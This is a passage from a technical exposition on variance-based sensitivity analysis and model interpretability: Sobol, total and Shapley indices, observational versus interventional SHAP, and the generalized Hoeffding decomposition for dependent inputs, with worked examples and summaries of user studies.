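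For some models, we can prove that a term is zero by reading the model's structure. The contribution of a leaf in a decision tree depends only on the inputs that the tree tests on the path to that leaf. So if no tree in the model tests x_i, then T_i is zero. If no path tests both x_i and x_j, their superset index is zero. If every path has at most two tests, there are no terms above order two. These results hold for any distribution of independent inputs.

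Someone who only needs accurate predictions on average can also argue that exact zeros don't matter, because if the terms we keep account for 97% of the variance, the others account for 3% in total, however many there are. This argument fails for questions such as whether a model ever uses an applicant's age.

A term can also be zero under one input distribution and nonzero under another. For example, a hospital model might use age only to raise the predicted risk for children under two. The total index of age is then zero on a ward for adults, but above zero when a children's hospital uses the same model.

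The input distribution affects whether a total index is zero only through the range it covers. A zero total index means that f does not vary with x_i outside a set of probability zero. Two distributions of independent inputs that give probability zero to the same sets therefore produce zeros in the same total and superset indices. This is true of any two normal distributions with positive variance. Shifting the mean of x1 from 0 to 1 in the running example gave x2 a main effect, but it cannot make x3 matter. Someone worried about unusual inputs can recompute the indices with a distribution that covers a wider range, and any zeros that remain hold throughout that range.

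### Whether people can read the terms that remain

A model with 20 inputs can have 190 heat maps, one for each pair of inputs. Few people would look through them all, but most can often be dropped. Hegselmann and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from 34 inputs, which allow 561 pair terms, and kept 34 of the pair terms. The chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor fell only from 0.852 to 0.850.

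They then showed eight of the model's curves and heat maps to twelve doctors. The doctors correctly answered 83% of 360 yes-or-no questions about these plots, where guessing would give about 50%, and typically felt certain they had understood. But they disagreed about which functions contradicted medical knowledge and should be removed. Complicated shapes, weak effects and outliers made the plots harder to interpret.

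The doctors looked at one function at a time. Understanding a model often means combining several functions, which seems to be much harder. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports a user study in which 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bicycle rentals. They got 34% right with a curve for the hour and heat maps for its interactions, and 54% right with a model that has only curves but uses different ones in different conditions, such as one for working days and one for days off. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert did no better than the whole group with the heat maps, getting 31% right, but they got 65% right with only curves.

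The study was small, its designers had invented the model that won, and everyone saw the two models in the same order. There is still good reason to expect the result, because the hour interacted with seven other inputs in the model with heat maps. In most cases, moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowered that model's prediction by 257 to 430 rentals, depending on those inputs. No single drawing shows this range, although together the drawings contain the whole model.

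Even a model with no interactions can overwhelm people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants used a linear model to estimate apartment prices in New York. Every main effect was a straight line and every interaction was zero. Participants saw a version with either two or eight inputs, and the coefficients were either visible or hidden. They all saw the same apartments and predictions.

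People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, which supports using few terms. In a later, unplanned analysis, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst. But people who saw the two-input model's coefficients did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients were also worse at correcting the model when it overpriced unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual, so the coefficients had probably distracted people.

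The number of terms is also a crude measure of difficulty, since one jagged curve can be harder to read than several straight lines. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), 57 people rated how demanding different curves were, and the number of kinks in a curve explained 86% of the variance in the ratings. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) trades off the difficulty of an explanation against accuracy. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, it measures difficulty by counting each bar in a chart, or each turn in a curve, as one visual chunk.

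Some researchers respond by restricting the terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps in popular models are too irregular to check against expert knowledge, and instead builds a model from 15 smooth bumps or dips, each depending on at most two inputs. On hourly bicycle rentals, its typical error was 66, higher than the 49 of an EBM with unrestricted heat maps but well below the 100 of an EBM with curves alone. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) builds each pair term by multiplying two curves, so the interactions between ten inputs of one kind and five of another need 15 curves instead of 50 heat maps.

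### Whether a zero in the model is a zero in the world

If T_i is zero, the model does not use x_i. But x_i may still be relevant to the outcome, because the learning algorithm can miss relevant inputs.

*A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) studies a model that multiplies each input by a learned weight and then fits a flexible function to the results, with a penalty that favours smoother functions. If training sets a weight to zero, the model ignores that input. When the penalty is large, the best model may ignore inputs that affect the outcome.

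A small penalty does not always solve the problem, because training may stop before it finds the best model. Suppose the outcome is x1·x2, where the two inputs are independent and have mean zero. Neither input alone helps predict the outcome, so if both weights are zero, a small change to either one brings no improvement and training can get stuck there. With the Gaussian kernel, a common choice, training can even miss main effects. If the outcome is x2² and x2 is standard normal, x2 is uncorrelated with the outcome, and training can again get stuck at zero. The Laplace kernel avoids this failure, but training can still miss the interaction x1·x2.

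Many models may also fit the same data about equally well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a method for exploring such models and notes that they can use many different sets of inputs. An input with a total index of zero in one good model may therefore have a large index in another.

One partial check is to refit the model on different parts of the data and see whether the zeros remain. The bicycle study did this for 24 datasets with 376 inputs in total, using five overlapping subsets of each dataset. For 77% of the inputs, all five fits agreed on whether the input needed more than one curve, which is how the model represents an interaction. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because the model can represent an interaction between two inputs by giving extra curves to either one. Even where all five fits agreed, they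 could have missed the same interaction, because they used the same algorithm.

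## Why the independent-input formulas fail when inputs are dependent

We now give every pair of inputs in the running example, f = x1 + x1·x2, a correlation of 0.5 and keep each input standard normal. The product x1·x2 then averages 0.5, so the mean of f is 0.5 instead of 0. The variance of the product rises from 1 to 1.25, and the product is still uncorrelated with x1, so the variance of f is 2.25 instead of 2.

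### The indices with correlated inputs

We can still compute closed and total indices, because their definitions use only conditional expectations and variances. If we know x1, the best guess for x2 is 0.5·x1, so

E[f | x1] = x1 + 0.5·x1².

For a standard normal input, x1 and x1² are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 2. E[f | x1] therefore has variance 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and the closed index of x1 is 1.5/2.25 = 2/3. The same steps for x2 give E[f | x2] = 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x2², which has variance 0.75, so the closed index of x2 is 1/3.

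The model does not use x3, but x3 carries information about both of the other inputs. The best guess for each of them is 0.5·x3. The expected product is 0.25·x3², plus the covariance of 0.25 that x1 and x2 still have once we know x3. So

E[f | x3] = 0.5·x3 + 0.25·x3² + 0.25,

which has variance 0.375 and gives x3 a closed index of 1/6. The three closed indices add up to 7/6, although each is supposed to be a share of the same variance.

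Knowing x2 and x3 reduces the variance of x1 from 1 to 2/3, so the remaining variance of f is (1 + x2)² × 2/3. This averages 4/3, so the total index of x1 is T_1 = (4/3)/2.25 = 0.593. That is less than its closed index of 0.667, which cannot happen when the inputs are independent. The total index of x2 is 0.296, also below its closed index, and the total index of x3 is 0.

The formula for interaction indices also fails. Subtracting the closed indices of x1 and x2 from that of the pair gives S_12 = 1 − 2/3 − 1/3 = 0, even though the model contains the product x1·x2. The same subtraction for x1 and x3 gives −0.13, but a component's variance cannot be negative.

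### Which steps needed independence

With independent inputs, we computed a conditional expectation by fixing some inputs and averaging f over the usual distribution of the others. This fails when inputs are dependent, because fixing some inputs changes the distribution of the others. When x3 is 2, x1 and x2 both average 1 instead of 0, and f averages 2.25 instead of 0.5. Because the average of f changes with x3, x3 gets credit for some of the variance of f even though it isn't in the formula.

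The closed indices sum to more than 1 because the variance identity fails. The identity leaves out the products of different components, which average zero when the inputs are independent. With dependent inputs, the recursion for independent inputs gives the main effects x1 + 0.5·x1² − 0.5 and 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x2² − 0.5, whose covariance is 0.375 rather than zero. Some of the information x1 gives about the output is also available from x2, and the sum counts it twice.

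When the inputs are independent, the total index of x1 is at least as large as its first-order index because it adds up every Sobol index whose set contains x1, including the first-order one. That sum is correct because the other inputs cannot help predict any component containing x1, which is no longer true when the inputs are dependent. The closed index of x1 then measures how much learning x1 first improves our prediction of the output, and the total index measures how much learning it last improves that prediction, when x2 and x3 already provide some information about x1. The total index can therefore be smaller than the closed index.

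When inputs are dependent, the recursion can produce an interaction term for a function that has no interaction. Owen and Prieur apply it to a weighted sum of two correlated normal inputs. For x1 + x2, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.5, the main effects are 1.5·x1 and 1.5·x2, which add up to more than the function, so the interaction term is −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 to cancel the excess. The variances of these three terms add up to 5.25, but the function's variance is 3.

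A better formula for the components cannot restore the simple variance shares when inputs are dependent. Il Idrissi and colleagues generalize the decomposition to dependent inputs. They prove that, when no inputs are duplicates, its components are all uncorrelated with each other for every f only if the inputs are independent.

### Keeping the conditional expectations

One response is to accept these indices but stop reading them as shares. A closed index of 1/6 for x3 still means that measuring only x3 would reduce the mean squared error of predicting f by a sixth. An engineer choosing a single sensor to install might want this number, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

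If f does not use an input, its total index is zero under any distribution, because f has no variance left once the other inputs are known. When inputs are dependent, however, a small total index does not show that the model makes little use of an input, because the input's value may be largely predictable from the others.

Dependence also makes estimation harder. Pick-freeze swaps one column at a time, which breaks the correlation between that column and the rest. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of Jansen's formula. One draws the new value of x_i from the distribution of X_i given the other inputs, and the other draws it from the overall distribution of X_i. Only the conditional draw gives the total index. In the running example, the conditional draw gives 0.593 for x1 and 0.296 for x2, while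 the unconditional draw gives 1.00 and 0.556. Both give 0 for x3.

The conditional draw requires a model of how the inputs depend on each other. Borgonovo and colleagues propose using ranks to convert each input to a normal scale, then predicting it from the others. They shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, add them to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the data if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the first conversion. Real data may not satisfy this condition.

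### Treating the inputs as independent

We could instead keep each input's own distribution and ignore the correlations. The running example then has the same indices as before: 0.5 for x1, 0.5 for the interaction, and 0 for everything involving x3. But these are shares of a variance of 2 around a mean of 0, while the model's actual outputs have a variance of 2.25 around a mean of 0.5.

A more serious problem is that we have to evaluate f at input combinations that hardly ever occur. Cases near x1 = 2 and x2 = −2 are about 47 times as common with independent inputs as with a correlation of 0.5, and at a correlation of 0.95 they would essentially never appear in the data. Borgonovo and colleagues repeat an example in which shuffling values in a table of people can produce retired children.

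Giles Hooker and colleagues objected in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that shuffling an input that depends on others creates combinations outside the data. The learning algorithm has no data to correct its predictions for these combinations, so the predictions may be close to arbitrary, but they still affect the importance scores. How much this matters depends on the model. For a linear regression, the paper shows that shuffling an input raises the total squared error, on average, by twice the squared coefficient times the input's sum of squared deviations from its mean. Correlations between inputs do not appear in this formula because a linear model keeps the same slope outside the data, a constraint that neural networks and sets of trees do not have.

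*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives an example in which nearly every input passed to the model is impossible. Suppose a data scientist adds a third column, x3 = x1·x2, before training. If we then fix x1 and x2 and draw x3 independently, x3 will almost never equal x1·x2.

A model's builder can also exploit these queries to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that a popular explanation method generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. This is strong evidence against relying on such explanations when auditing a hostile party, but it does not show how large the errors are for models not designed to deceive.

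How f behaves outside the data still matters to someone who plans to use the model on a different population, or who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails and sends a wrong value. For someone who will only use the model on cases like the training data, that behaviour is mostly irrelevant.

### Transforming the inputs

Another idea is to replace the inputs with independent ones and then use the ordinary formulas. The Rosenblatt transform does this one input at a time. It keeps the first input, replaces the second with its percentile among cases with the same first input, replaces the third with its percentile among cases with the same first two, and so on. Together, the new inputs contain the same information as the old ones.

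The result depends on where we start. If x1 comes first and x2 second in the running example, we can write

x2 = 0.5·x1 + 0.866·z,

where z is standard normal and independent of x1. Substituting this gives f = x1 + 0.5·x1² + 0.866·x1·z. The main effect of x1 then has an index of 2/3, its interaction with z has an index of 1/3, and x3 gets nothing. If the order is x3, x1, x2, then x3 has a first-order index of 1/6 and a total index of 0.39. The model and the data are the same in both cases.

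Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, describe a method that reports four indices for each input: a first-order and a total index with the input placed first, and the same two with it placed last. The indices from the first position include what the input shares with the others, while those from the last position exclude it. For x3, the four indices are 0.17, 0.39, 0 and 0, which fairly describes an input that carries information but is unused. However, the indices do not divide the variance among the inputs, and estimating them requires knowing the inputs' dependence, as either conditional distributions or a matrix of rank correlations.

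The Nataf transform converts each input to a normal scale and then removes the correlations with a linear transformation. The transformed inputs are independent only if the original inputs have a Gaussian copula. If the correlations are removed one input at a time, the results again depend on the order of the inputs. A symmetric version avoids this, but each new input is then a mixture of all the original ones, so its index can't be attributed to any one of them. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) note in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* that Gram-Schmidt, a standard procedure for removing correlations, also depends on the order, so analysts have to repeat it for many orders to interpret the results.

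An older remedy is to group correlated inputs and compute indices only for whole groups. This works if the groups are independent of each other. In the running example, though, all three inputs belong to one group, whose index is 1.

### Shapley effects with dependent inputs

If the order matters, we can average over all orders, which gives the Shapley effects. In the running example, learning x3 raises the closed index by 1/6 if it comes first, 1/27 if we already know only x1, 2/27 if we already know only x2, and 0 if it comes last. Of the six possible orders, two put x3 first, two put it last, one puts it after only x1, and one puts it after only x2. The average increase is 2/27, or 7.4%.

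Learning an input can never make the best prediction worse, so Shapley effects are never negative, and they add up to 1. Owen and Prieur recommend them for dependent inputs for these reasons and because they exist for any input distribution as long as f has finite variance. They also stay the same if an input is put on another scale, such as a logarithmic one. Iooss and Prieur point out that when inputs are dependent, the first-order and total indices no longer bound the Shapley effect from below and above. For x1, the first-order index is 0.667, the Shapley effect is 0.620 and the total index is 0.593.

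But x3, which the model doesn't use, still gets 7.4% of the variance, an effect researchers call "Shapley's joke". In the simplest case, f = x1 with a second input whose correlation with x1 is ρ, the unused input gets a share of ρ²/2, which approaches one half as ρ approaches 1.

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, avoid this problem by dividing the variance in proportion to what inputs contribute, instead of splitting joint contributions equally. Their method uses the total indices of groups of inputs, where a group's total index is the share of variance that remains when we know every input outside the group. They prove that unused inputs get exactly zero and all others get more than zero, provided that no input is a function of the others. In the running example, x3 has a total index of zero and drops out. The shares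 of x1 and x2 are then proportional to the total indices of the groups {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, which are 2/3 and 1/3.

| Measure, at correlation 0.5 | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed index | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.167 |
| Total index | 0.593 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.889 |
| Shapley effect | 0.620 | 0.306 | 0.074 | 1 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |

Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects can also differ a lot for inputs that the model uses. Herin and colleagues study the model x1 + β·x2 + x3, where x2 and x3 are correlated and x1 is independent of both. If β is 3, then as the correlation approaches 1, the Shapley effects of x2 and x3 both approach 47%, while their proportional marginal effects approach 85% and 9%. The equal shares make sense as a measure of information, because two nearly identical inputs predict the output equally well. The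 unequal shares better reflect the model's coefficients. Herin and colleagues suggest computing both.

Proportional marginal effects differ from Shapley effects in more than their treatment of unused inputs. When the inputs of the running example are independent, the proportional marginal effects are still 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley effects are 3/4 and 1/4. An analyst who uses proportional marginal effects therefore gives up the equal split of interactions that Shapley effects provide. Neither measure separates main effects from interactions. That requires components, which the generalized decomposition defines for dependent inputs.

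### Observational and interventional SHAP

SHAP values for single predictions involve the same choice between using conditional expectations and ignoring the dependence. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines them with conditional expectations, the observational version. Because conditional expectations are hard to compute, the paper approximates them by assuming independent inputs, which gives the interventional version.

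Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional SHAP, which was introduced as an approximation to observational SHAP, is the correct definition. Their example is f = x1 with two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its mean. Observational SHAP splits this difference equally, giving 0.25 to each input, while interventional SHAP gives all 0.5 to x1.

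Janzing and colleagues argue more generally that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the world. To find the effect of one input, we set it to a value and average the output over the usual distribution of the other inputs, which gives the interventional average. They therefore objected to researchers' attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately. They note that the SHAP software for trees has since changed to match their view.

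In the running example, the two versions of SHAP can give very different values. When x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 2, the output is 0, which is 0.5 below the mean. Interventional SHAP gives −0.25 to x1, −0.25 to x2 and 0 to x3. Observational SHAP gives −0.76, −0.43 and +0.69. A high x3 makes a high output likely, so x3 gets a positive value, and x1 and x2 get more negative values because they are lower than expected given x3. Changing x3 has no effect on the output, so it would be wrong to read +0.69 as the effect of changing it.

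The strongest argument for the observational version is that it can help find proxies. A lender can leave race out of a model but still use the applicant's neighbourhood, which may be strongly correlated with race. The interventional score for race would be zero, but an observational score could reveal the connection. Chen and colleagues mention this use but add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

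Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". The observational version needs a conditional distribution for each of the 2^d sets of known inputs, so the user must also model the inputs, and errors in that model carry into the explanation. The interventional version needs no such model but requires evaluating f outside the data. Kumar and colleagues favor neither version and advise against using Shapley values to explain models, except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

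Janzing and colleagues seem right that only the interventional version measures what the program does with an input. But they do not show that every user wants to measure that, or answer the extrapolation objection. A user who wants to know what they can infer about the output from an input needs the observational version, despite its estimation problems.

Chen and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the explanation method. In their gene example, they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear regression that tends to spread its weights over correlated inputs. The elastic net used more of the correlated genes, so even with interventional scores, the credit was divided among them.

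### Exact duplicates

When x2 is an exact copy of x1, the functions x1 + x1·x2, x1 + x1² and x2 + x2² give the same output for every input that can occur, so none of these methods can determine whether a term belongs to x1 or to x2. The same is true of any other method that uses only the joint distribution of the inputs and the output.

When x1 and x2 are copies of each other and either one determines the output, both have a closed index of 1 and a total index of 0. Removing every input with a total index of 0 would therefore discard everything the output depends on. The Rosenblatt transform assigns all the variance to whichever copy comes first. Shapley effects give the two copies equal shares, whatever the model's formula. Owen and Prieur show that the shares are equal whenever each of two inputs determines the other, even for 1,000,000·x1 + x2 with x1 equal to 1,000,000·x2. They find this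 reasonable because the output is a function of either input alone.

Interventional methods give different answers for the three functions because they evaluate f at points where x1 and x2 differ. They give all the credit to x1 for x1 + x1², and to x2 for x2 + x2². These answers are correct about the formula, but which formula a learning algorithm produces may be arbitrary. For example, when two columns are identical, a decision-tree program may split on the one that comes first in the table.

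Duplicating an input can also change the scores of other inputs. Kumar and colleagues work out how observational Shapley values change when we add a copy of an input, and their formulas also apply to Shapley effects. For the product x1·x2 with independent inputs of mean zero, each input has a Shapley effect of 1/2. If we add a copy of x2 as a third input, the effect of x1 rises to 2/3, and x2 and its copy get 1/6 each. Their total of 1/3 is less than x2 had alone, although the function's outputs are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore disagree if one of them included a copy of a sensitive input.

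Deciding how to score x2 and its copy requires knowledge from outside the data. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and co-authors to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If we know that x2 causes its copy, the copy then gets a score of zero and the other inputs keep their original scores. Without such knowledge, we have to merge the duplicates or exclude them. The generalized decomposition of Il Idrissi and colleagues excludes them, since it is unique only under conditions that rule out inputs that determine one another.

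## The generalized decomposition for dependent inputs

When inputs are dependent, no decomposition keeps its components uncorrelated with each other for every f. The generalized decomposition requires only a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, under which each component is uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own inputs. For example, f_12 must be uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone. But f_1 may be correlated with f_2, and f_12 with f_3 or f_13.

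As a formula, the condition is

E[f_S(X_S) · g(X_T)] = 0

for every strict subset T of S and every function g with finite variance. The empty set counts as a subset, so every component except the constant has mean zero.

Stone's 1994 paper already contains this condition, as Ferrere and colleagues note in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. In 2007 Hooker turned it into a constrained least-squares problem. We choose one function g_S for each set of inputs so as to minimize

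E[(f(X) − Σ g_S(X_S))²],

and we allow only functions that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. The minimum is zero. Without the constraint, many choices would reach it, including the trivial decomposition.

Chastaing and colleagues show that a shorter constraint is equivalent:

E[f_S | all inputs in S except i] = 0, for every i in S.

This condition is enough because any function g of a strict subset of S omits at least one input i in S. Given the other inputs in S, g is fixed and f_S averages to zero over x_i, so their product also averages to zero. The condition is the same as the earlier rule for independent inputs, that a component averages to zero over each of its inputs, except that the average over x_i now uses its distribution given the other inputs in S.

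When x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, the two terms of x1 + x2 already satisfy the constraint because each has mean zero. The generalized decomposition therefore keeps them as the main effects and adds no interaction, whereas the recursion for independent inputs produced a spurious one.

### The running example with correlated inputs

We return to f = x1 + x1·x2, where every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5 and the mean of f is 0.5. Since f does not depend on x3, we try a decomposition in which every component containing x3 is zero. That leaves f_1, f_2 and f_12.

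If we average f = f_∅ + f_1 + f_2 + f_12 over all cases with the same x1, the interaction disappears. The same happens when we hold x2 fixed. This gives two equations:

f_1 = E[f − f_2 | X1] − f_∅,

f_2 = E[f − f_1 | X2] − f_∅.

The recursion for independent inputs leaves f_2 out of the first equation and f_1 out of the second because their averages are zero. Here the averages aren't zero, so we have to solve the equations together.

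We guess that f_1 = x1 + a·(x1² − 1) and f_2 = b·(x2² − 1). When we know x1, the term x2² − 1 averages 0.25·(x1² − 1), and f − 0.5 averages x1 + 0.5·(x1² − 1). The first equation therefore requires a + 0.25·b = 0.5. The second requires b + 0.25·a = 0.5 in the same way, and its terms in x2 cancel. So a and b are both 0.4, and the decomposition is

- f_∅ = 0.5
- f_1 = x1 + 0.4·(x1² − 1)
- f_2 = 0.4·(x2² − 1)
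- f_12 = x1·x2 − 0.4·x1² − 0.4·x2² + 0.3.

The product x1·x2 now contributes to both main effects. Positively correlated inputs tend to have the same sign, so their product tends to be large when either is far from zero, and x1² can predict part of it. With a correlation of −0.5, both coefficients would be −0.4.

Chastaing and colleagues get this step wrong in their first numerical example, where they decompose x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with correlated inputs. They take x1·x2 minus its mean as the interaction, but that function is correlated with x1², so it violates hierarchical orthogonality. The "analytical" indices they compare their estimates with are therefore not those of the generalized decomposition.

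### Why there is only one solution

We have found one decomposition of the running example, but another might satisfy the same constraint and give x3 a role. Chastaing and colleagues rule this out for distributions that meet a condition on the density p of the inputs. There must be a constant M above zero such that, for every split of the inputs into a group S and the remaining inputs R,

p(x) ≥ M · p_S(x_S) · p_R(x_R),

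where p_S and p_R are the densities of the two groups. In words, no combination of values may be less than M times as common as it would be if the two groups were independent.

Suppose f has two decompositions. For each set S, let d_S be the difference between the two components. The differences add up to zero, and each of them satisfies hierarchical orthogonality. The proof then removes them one at a time:

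1. Choose a set S that is not inside any larger set whose difference is still in the sum.
2. The sum of all the differences has a mean square of zero. By the density condition, its mean square is also zero if we draw X_S and X_R independently of each other.
3. In that independent draw, fix X_R. Every other difference d_T is now a function of only those inputs that T shares with S. These are a strict subset of S, so d_S is uncorrelated with d_T.
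4. The mean square of the sum is therefore at least the mean square of d_S, so d_S is zero. Drop it and return to step 1.

Chastaing and colleagues prove a stronger inequality by the same route. For n components h_S that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality,

E[(Σ h_S)²] ≥ δ^(n−1) · Σ E[h_S²], with δ = 1 − √(1 − M).

It follows that a small function cannot have arbitrarily large components that cancel. The proof that a decomposition exists also relies on this fact. But the guarantee is weak. With M = 0.5 and the eight components of a three-input model, the inequality still allows the components' mean squares to add up to 5,400 times the mean square of f.

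### Conditions on the input distribution

Stone and Hooker used a simpler condition, as do Ferrere and colleagues. They assume that the inputs lie in a box and that their density everywhere in the box is between two positive constants. This implies the density condition of Chastaing and colleagues, but many real datasets violate both. Latitude and longitude in the housing data violate them because the box around California includes a stretch of the Pacific with no districts.

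Il Idrissi and colleagues replace the density condition with two others. One, which they call non-perfect functional dependence, requires that for any two groups of inputs, anything we could learn from each group alone can also be learned from the inputs they share. This excludes copies and, more generally, any group of inputs that determines an input outside it. It also excludes milder cases, such as x1 and x2 always having the same sign. Either input would then reveal that sign, so we could put a term that depends only on the sign into f_1 or f_2.

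The other condition, non-degenerate stochastic dependence, limits how strongly groups of inputs can be correlated. It requires a particular matrix to be positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are above zero. The matrix has one row and one column for each set of inputs, and its diagonal entries are 1. The entry for two different sets A and B is minus the largest possible correlation between a function of X_A and a function of X_B, after removing from both functions whatever the shared inputs can predict.

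For two inputs, this condition means that the correlation between any function of one and any function of the other must stay below some fixed number less than 1. For two normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the largest such correlation is 0.5, so they meet this condition, but they fail the density condition. Cases near x1 = 4 and x2 = −4 are about 7.7 million times rarer than they would be with independent inputs, and this ratio grows without bound further out in the same direction.

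With three normal inputs the matrix condition is much stricter. If every pair has the same positive correlation, the matrix is positive definite only when that correlation is below 1/3. At 0.5 its smallest eigenvalue is −0.43. The full running example therefore fails all of these conditions:

| Inputs | Density between two positive constants | Density condition with M | The two conditions of Il Idrissi |
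|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs in a square, density between half and twice the average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two normal inputs, independent in half of cases and correlated at 0.5 in the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two normal inputs correlated at 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Two binary inputs, one of the four combinations impossible | No | No | Yes |
| Three normal inputs, every pair correlated at 0.5 | No | No | No |
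| Two identical inputs | No | No | No |

But each condition is only sufficient, so a distribution can fail all three and still give a unique decomposition. For the running example, we can prove uniqueness directly. Any function of normal inputs with finite variance is a sum of uncorrelated polynomials, one for each degree, and conditional expectations never mix the degrees. For instance, the mean of x2² − 1 given x1 is 0.25·(x1² − 1). So we only need to compare decompositions made of polynomials.

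Suppose two of these decompositions differ, and again write d_S for the differences, which add up to zero. The difference d_123 is uncorrelated with all the others. Since the others add up to −d_123, d_123 is uncorrelated with itself, so it is zero. Setting x3 to 0 then makes d_12 equal to a function of x1 plus a function of x2. But d_12 is uncorrelated with every function of x1 and every function of x2, so it is also zero. The same argument shows that the differences for the other two pairs are zero, and setting two inputs to 0 shows the same for the single-input terms. The decomposition above is therefore the only one. This argument works for any number of normal inputs, as long as none of them is an exact linear combination of the others.

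### Zeros survive dependence

The zeros for x3 are an instance of a general rule. Suppose f is a sum of functions that each use only some of the inputs, such as

f = h(x1, x2) + k(x2, x3).

Then, if the generalized decomposition exists and is unique, f has no component that contains both x1 and x3, no matter how the inputs depend on each other.

To prove this, we decompose h using only x1 and x2, and k using only x2 and x3. We can do this because the theorem of Il Idrissi and colleagues covers every subset of the inputs. Hierarchical orthogonality concerns only the inputs inside a component, so these components still satisfy it when we bring back the third input. We then add up the components that belong to the same set, here the two constants and the two functions of x2. The sums still satisfy the condition, because if two functions are both uncorrelated with a third, so is their sum. The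 result is a decomposition of f that satisfies hierarchical orthogonality. Only one such decomposition exists, so this is the generalized decomposition, and it contains no term for x1 and x3 together or for all three inputs.

If a model is a sum of functions, f_S is zero unless one of those functions uses every input in S. A sum of one-input functions therefore has no interactions, a sum of two-input functions has no components of order three, and a model that ignores an input has no component containing that input. *Explaining Models under Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution via Hoeffding Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) calls the last case the exclusion property, proves it for binary inputs, and notes that any importance measure computed from the components inherits it. Closed indices and ordinary Shapley effects do not have this property.

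Conversely, if every component containing x_i is zero, the remaining components add up to f, so f does not vary with x_i. These zeros therefore mean the same as a total index of zero with independent inputs. Likewise, if every component containing both x_i and x_j is zero, this means the same as a superset index of zero.

A component that is zero can become nonzero when the dependence between the inputs changes, if a larger set containing its inputs has a nonzero component. For example, the main effect of x2 is zero when the inputs are independent, but it is 0.4·(x2² − 1) at a correlation of 0.5.

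The rule also applies only to the full decomposition. If we approximate the running example by the best sum of one-input functions, the result is

0.5 + x1 + 0.389·(x1² − 1) + 0.389·(x2² − 1) + 0.056·(x3² − 1).

The unused input x3 now has a curve because f_12 is slightly correlated with x3². Without a pair term, the least-squares fit uses x3 to approximate part of f_12. This cannot happen when the inputs are independent.

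### Oblique projections

The difference between a component and a conditional expectation has a geometric explanation. Functions can be pictured as arrows, with uncorrelated functions at right angles. The conditional expectation of f given x1, which is the best prediction of f from x1, is the orthogonal projection of f onto the functions of x1. The projections for x1 and x2 add up correctly if the functions of x1 are at right angles to those of x2, but overlap if they are not.

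An oblique projection onto the functions of x1 moves parallel to the other components instead of at a right angle to the functions of x1, like reading coordinates on a map whose grid lines cross at a slant. For example, if f = x1 + 0.2·x2 and the inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.8, the best prediction of f from x1 is 0.84·x1, because a high x1 tends to come with a low x2. The oblique projection is x1, the term in the formula.

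Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the Möbius formula for independent inputs still works if we replace each conditional expectation E[f | X_T] with an oblique projection, M_T:

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · M_T, summed over all subsets T of S.

Here M_T is the sum of the components for all subsets of T. In the running example, M_1 is 0.1 + x1 + 0.4·x1², while E[f | X1] is x1 + 0.5·x1². For x3, the oblique projection is the constant 0.5, but the conditional expectation varies with x3. The formula is little help with computation because we need the components to find the oblique projections. It does show how the components differ from the terms behind observational SHAP, which come from the same formula with conditional expectations in place of oblique projections.

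### Structural and correlative contributions

To divide the variance of f among correlated components, we have to include their covariances:

Var(f) = Σ [Var(f_S) + Σ Cov(f_S, f_T)],

where the outer sum runs over all non-empty sets S and the inner one over all other sets T. Il Idrissi and colleagues call Var(f_S) the structural contribution of S, and the sum of its covariances with the other components its correlative contribution. Adding the two gives Cov(f_S, f). If we divide this by Var(f), we get a combined share, and the combined shares of all the components add up to 1. With independent inputs the correlative contributions are zero, and the shares are the usual Sobol indices.

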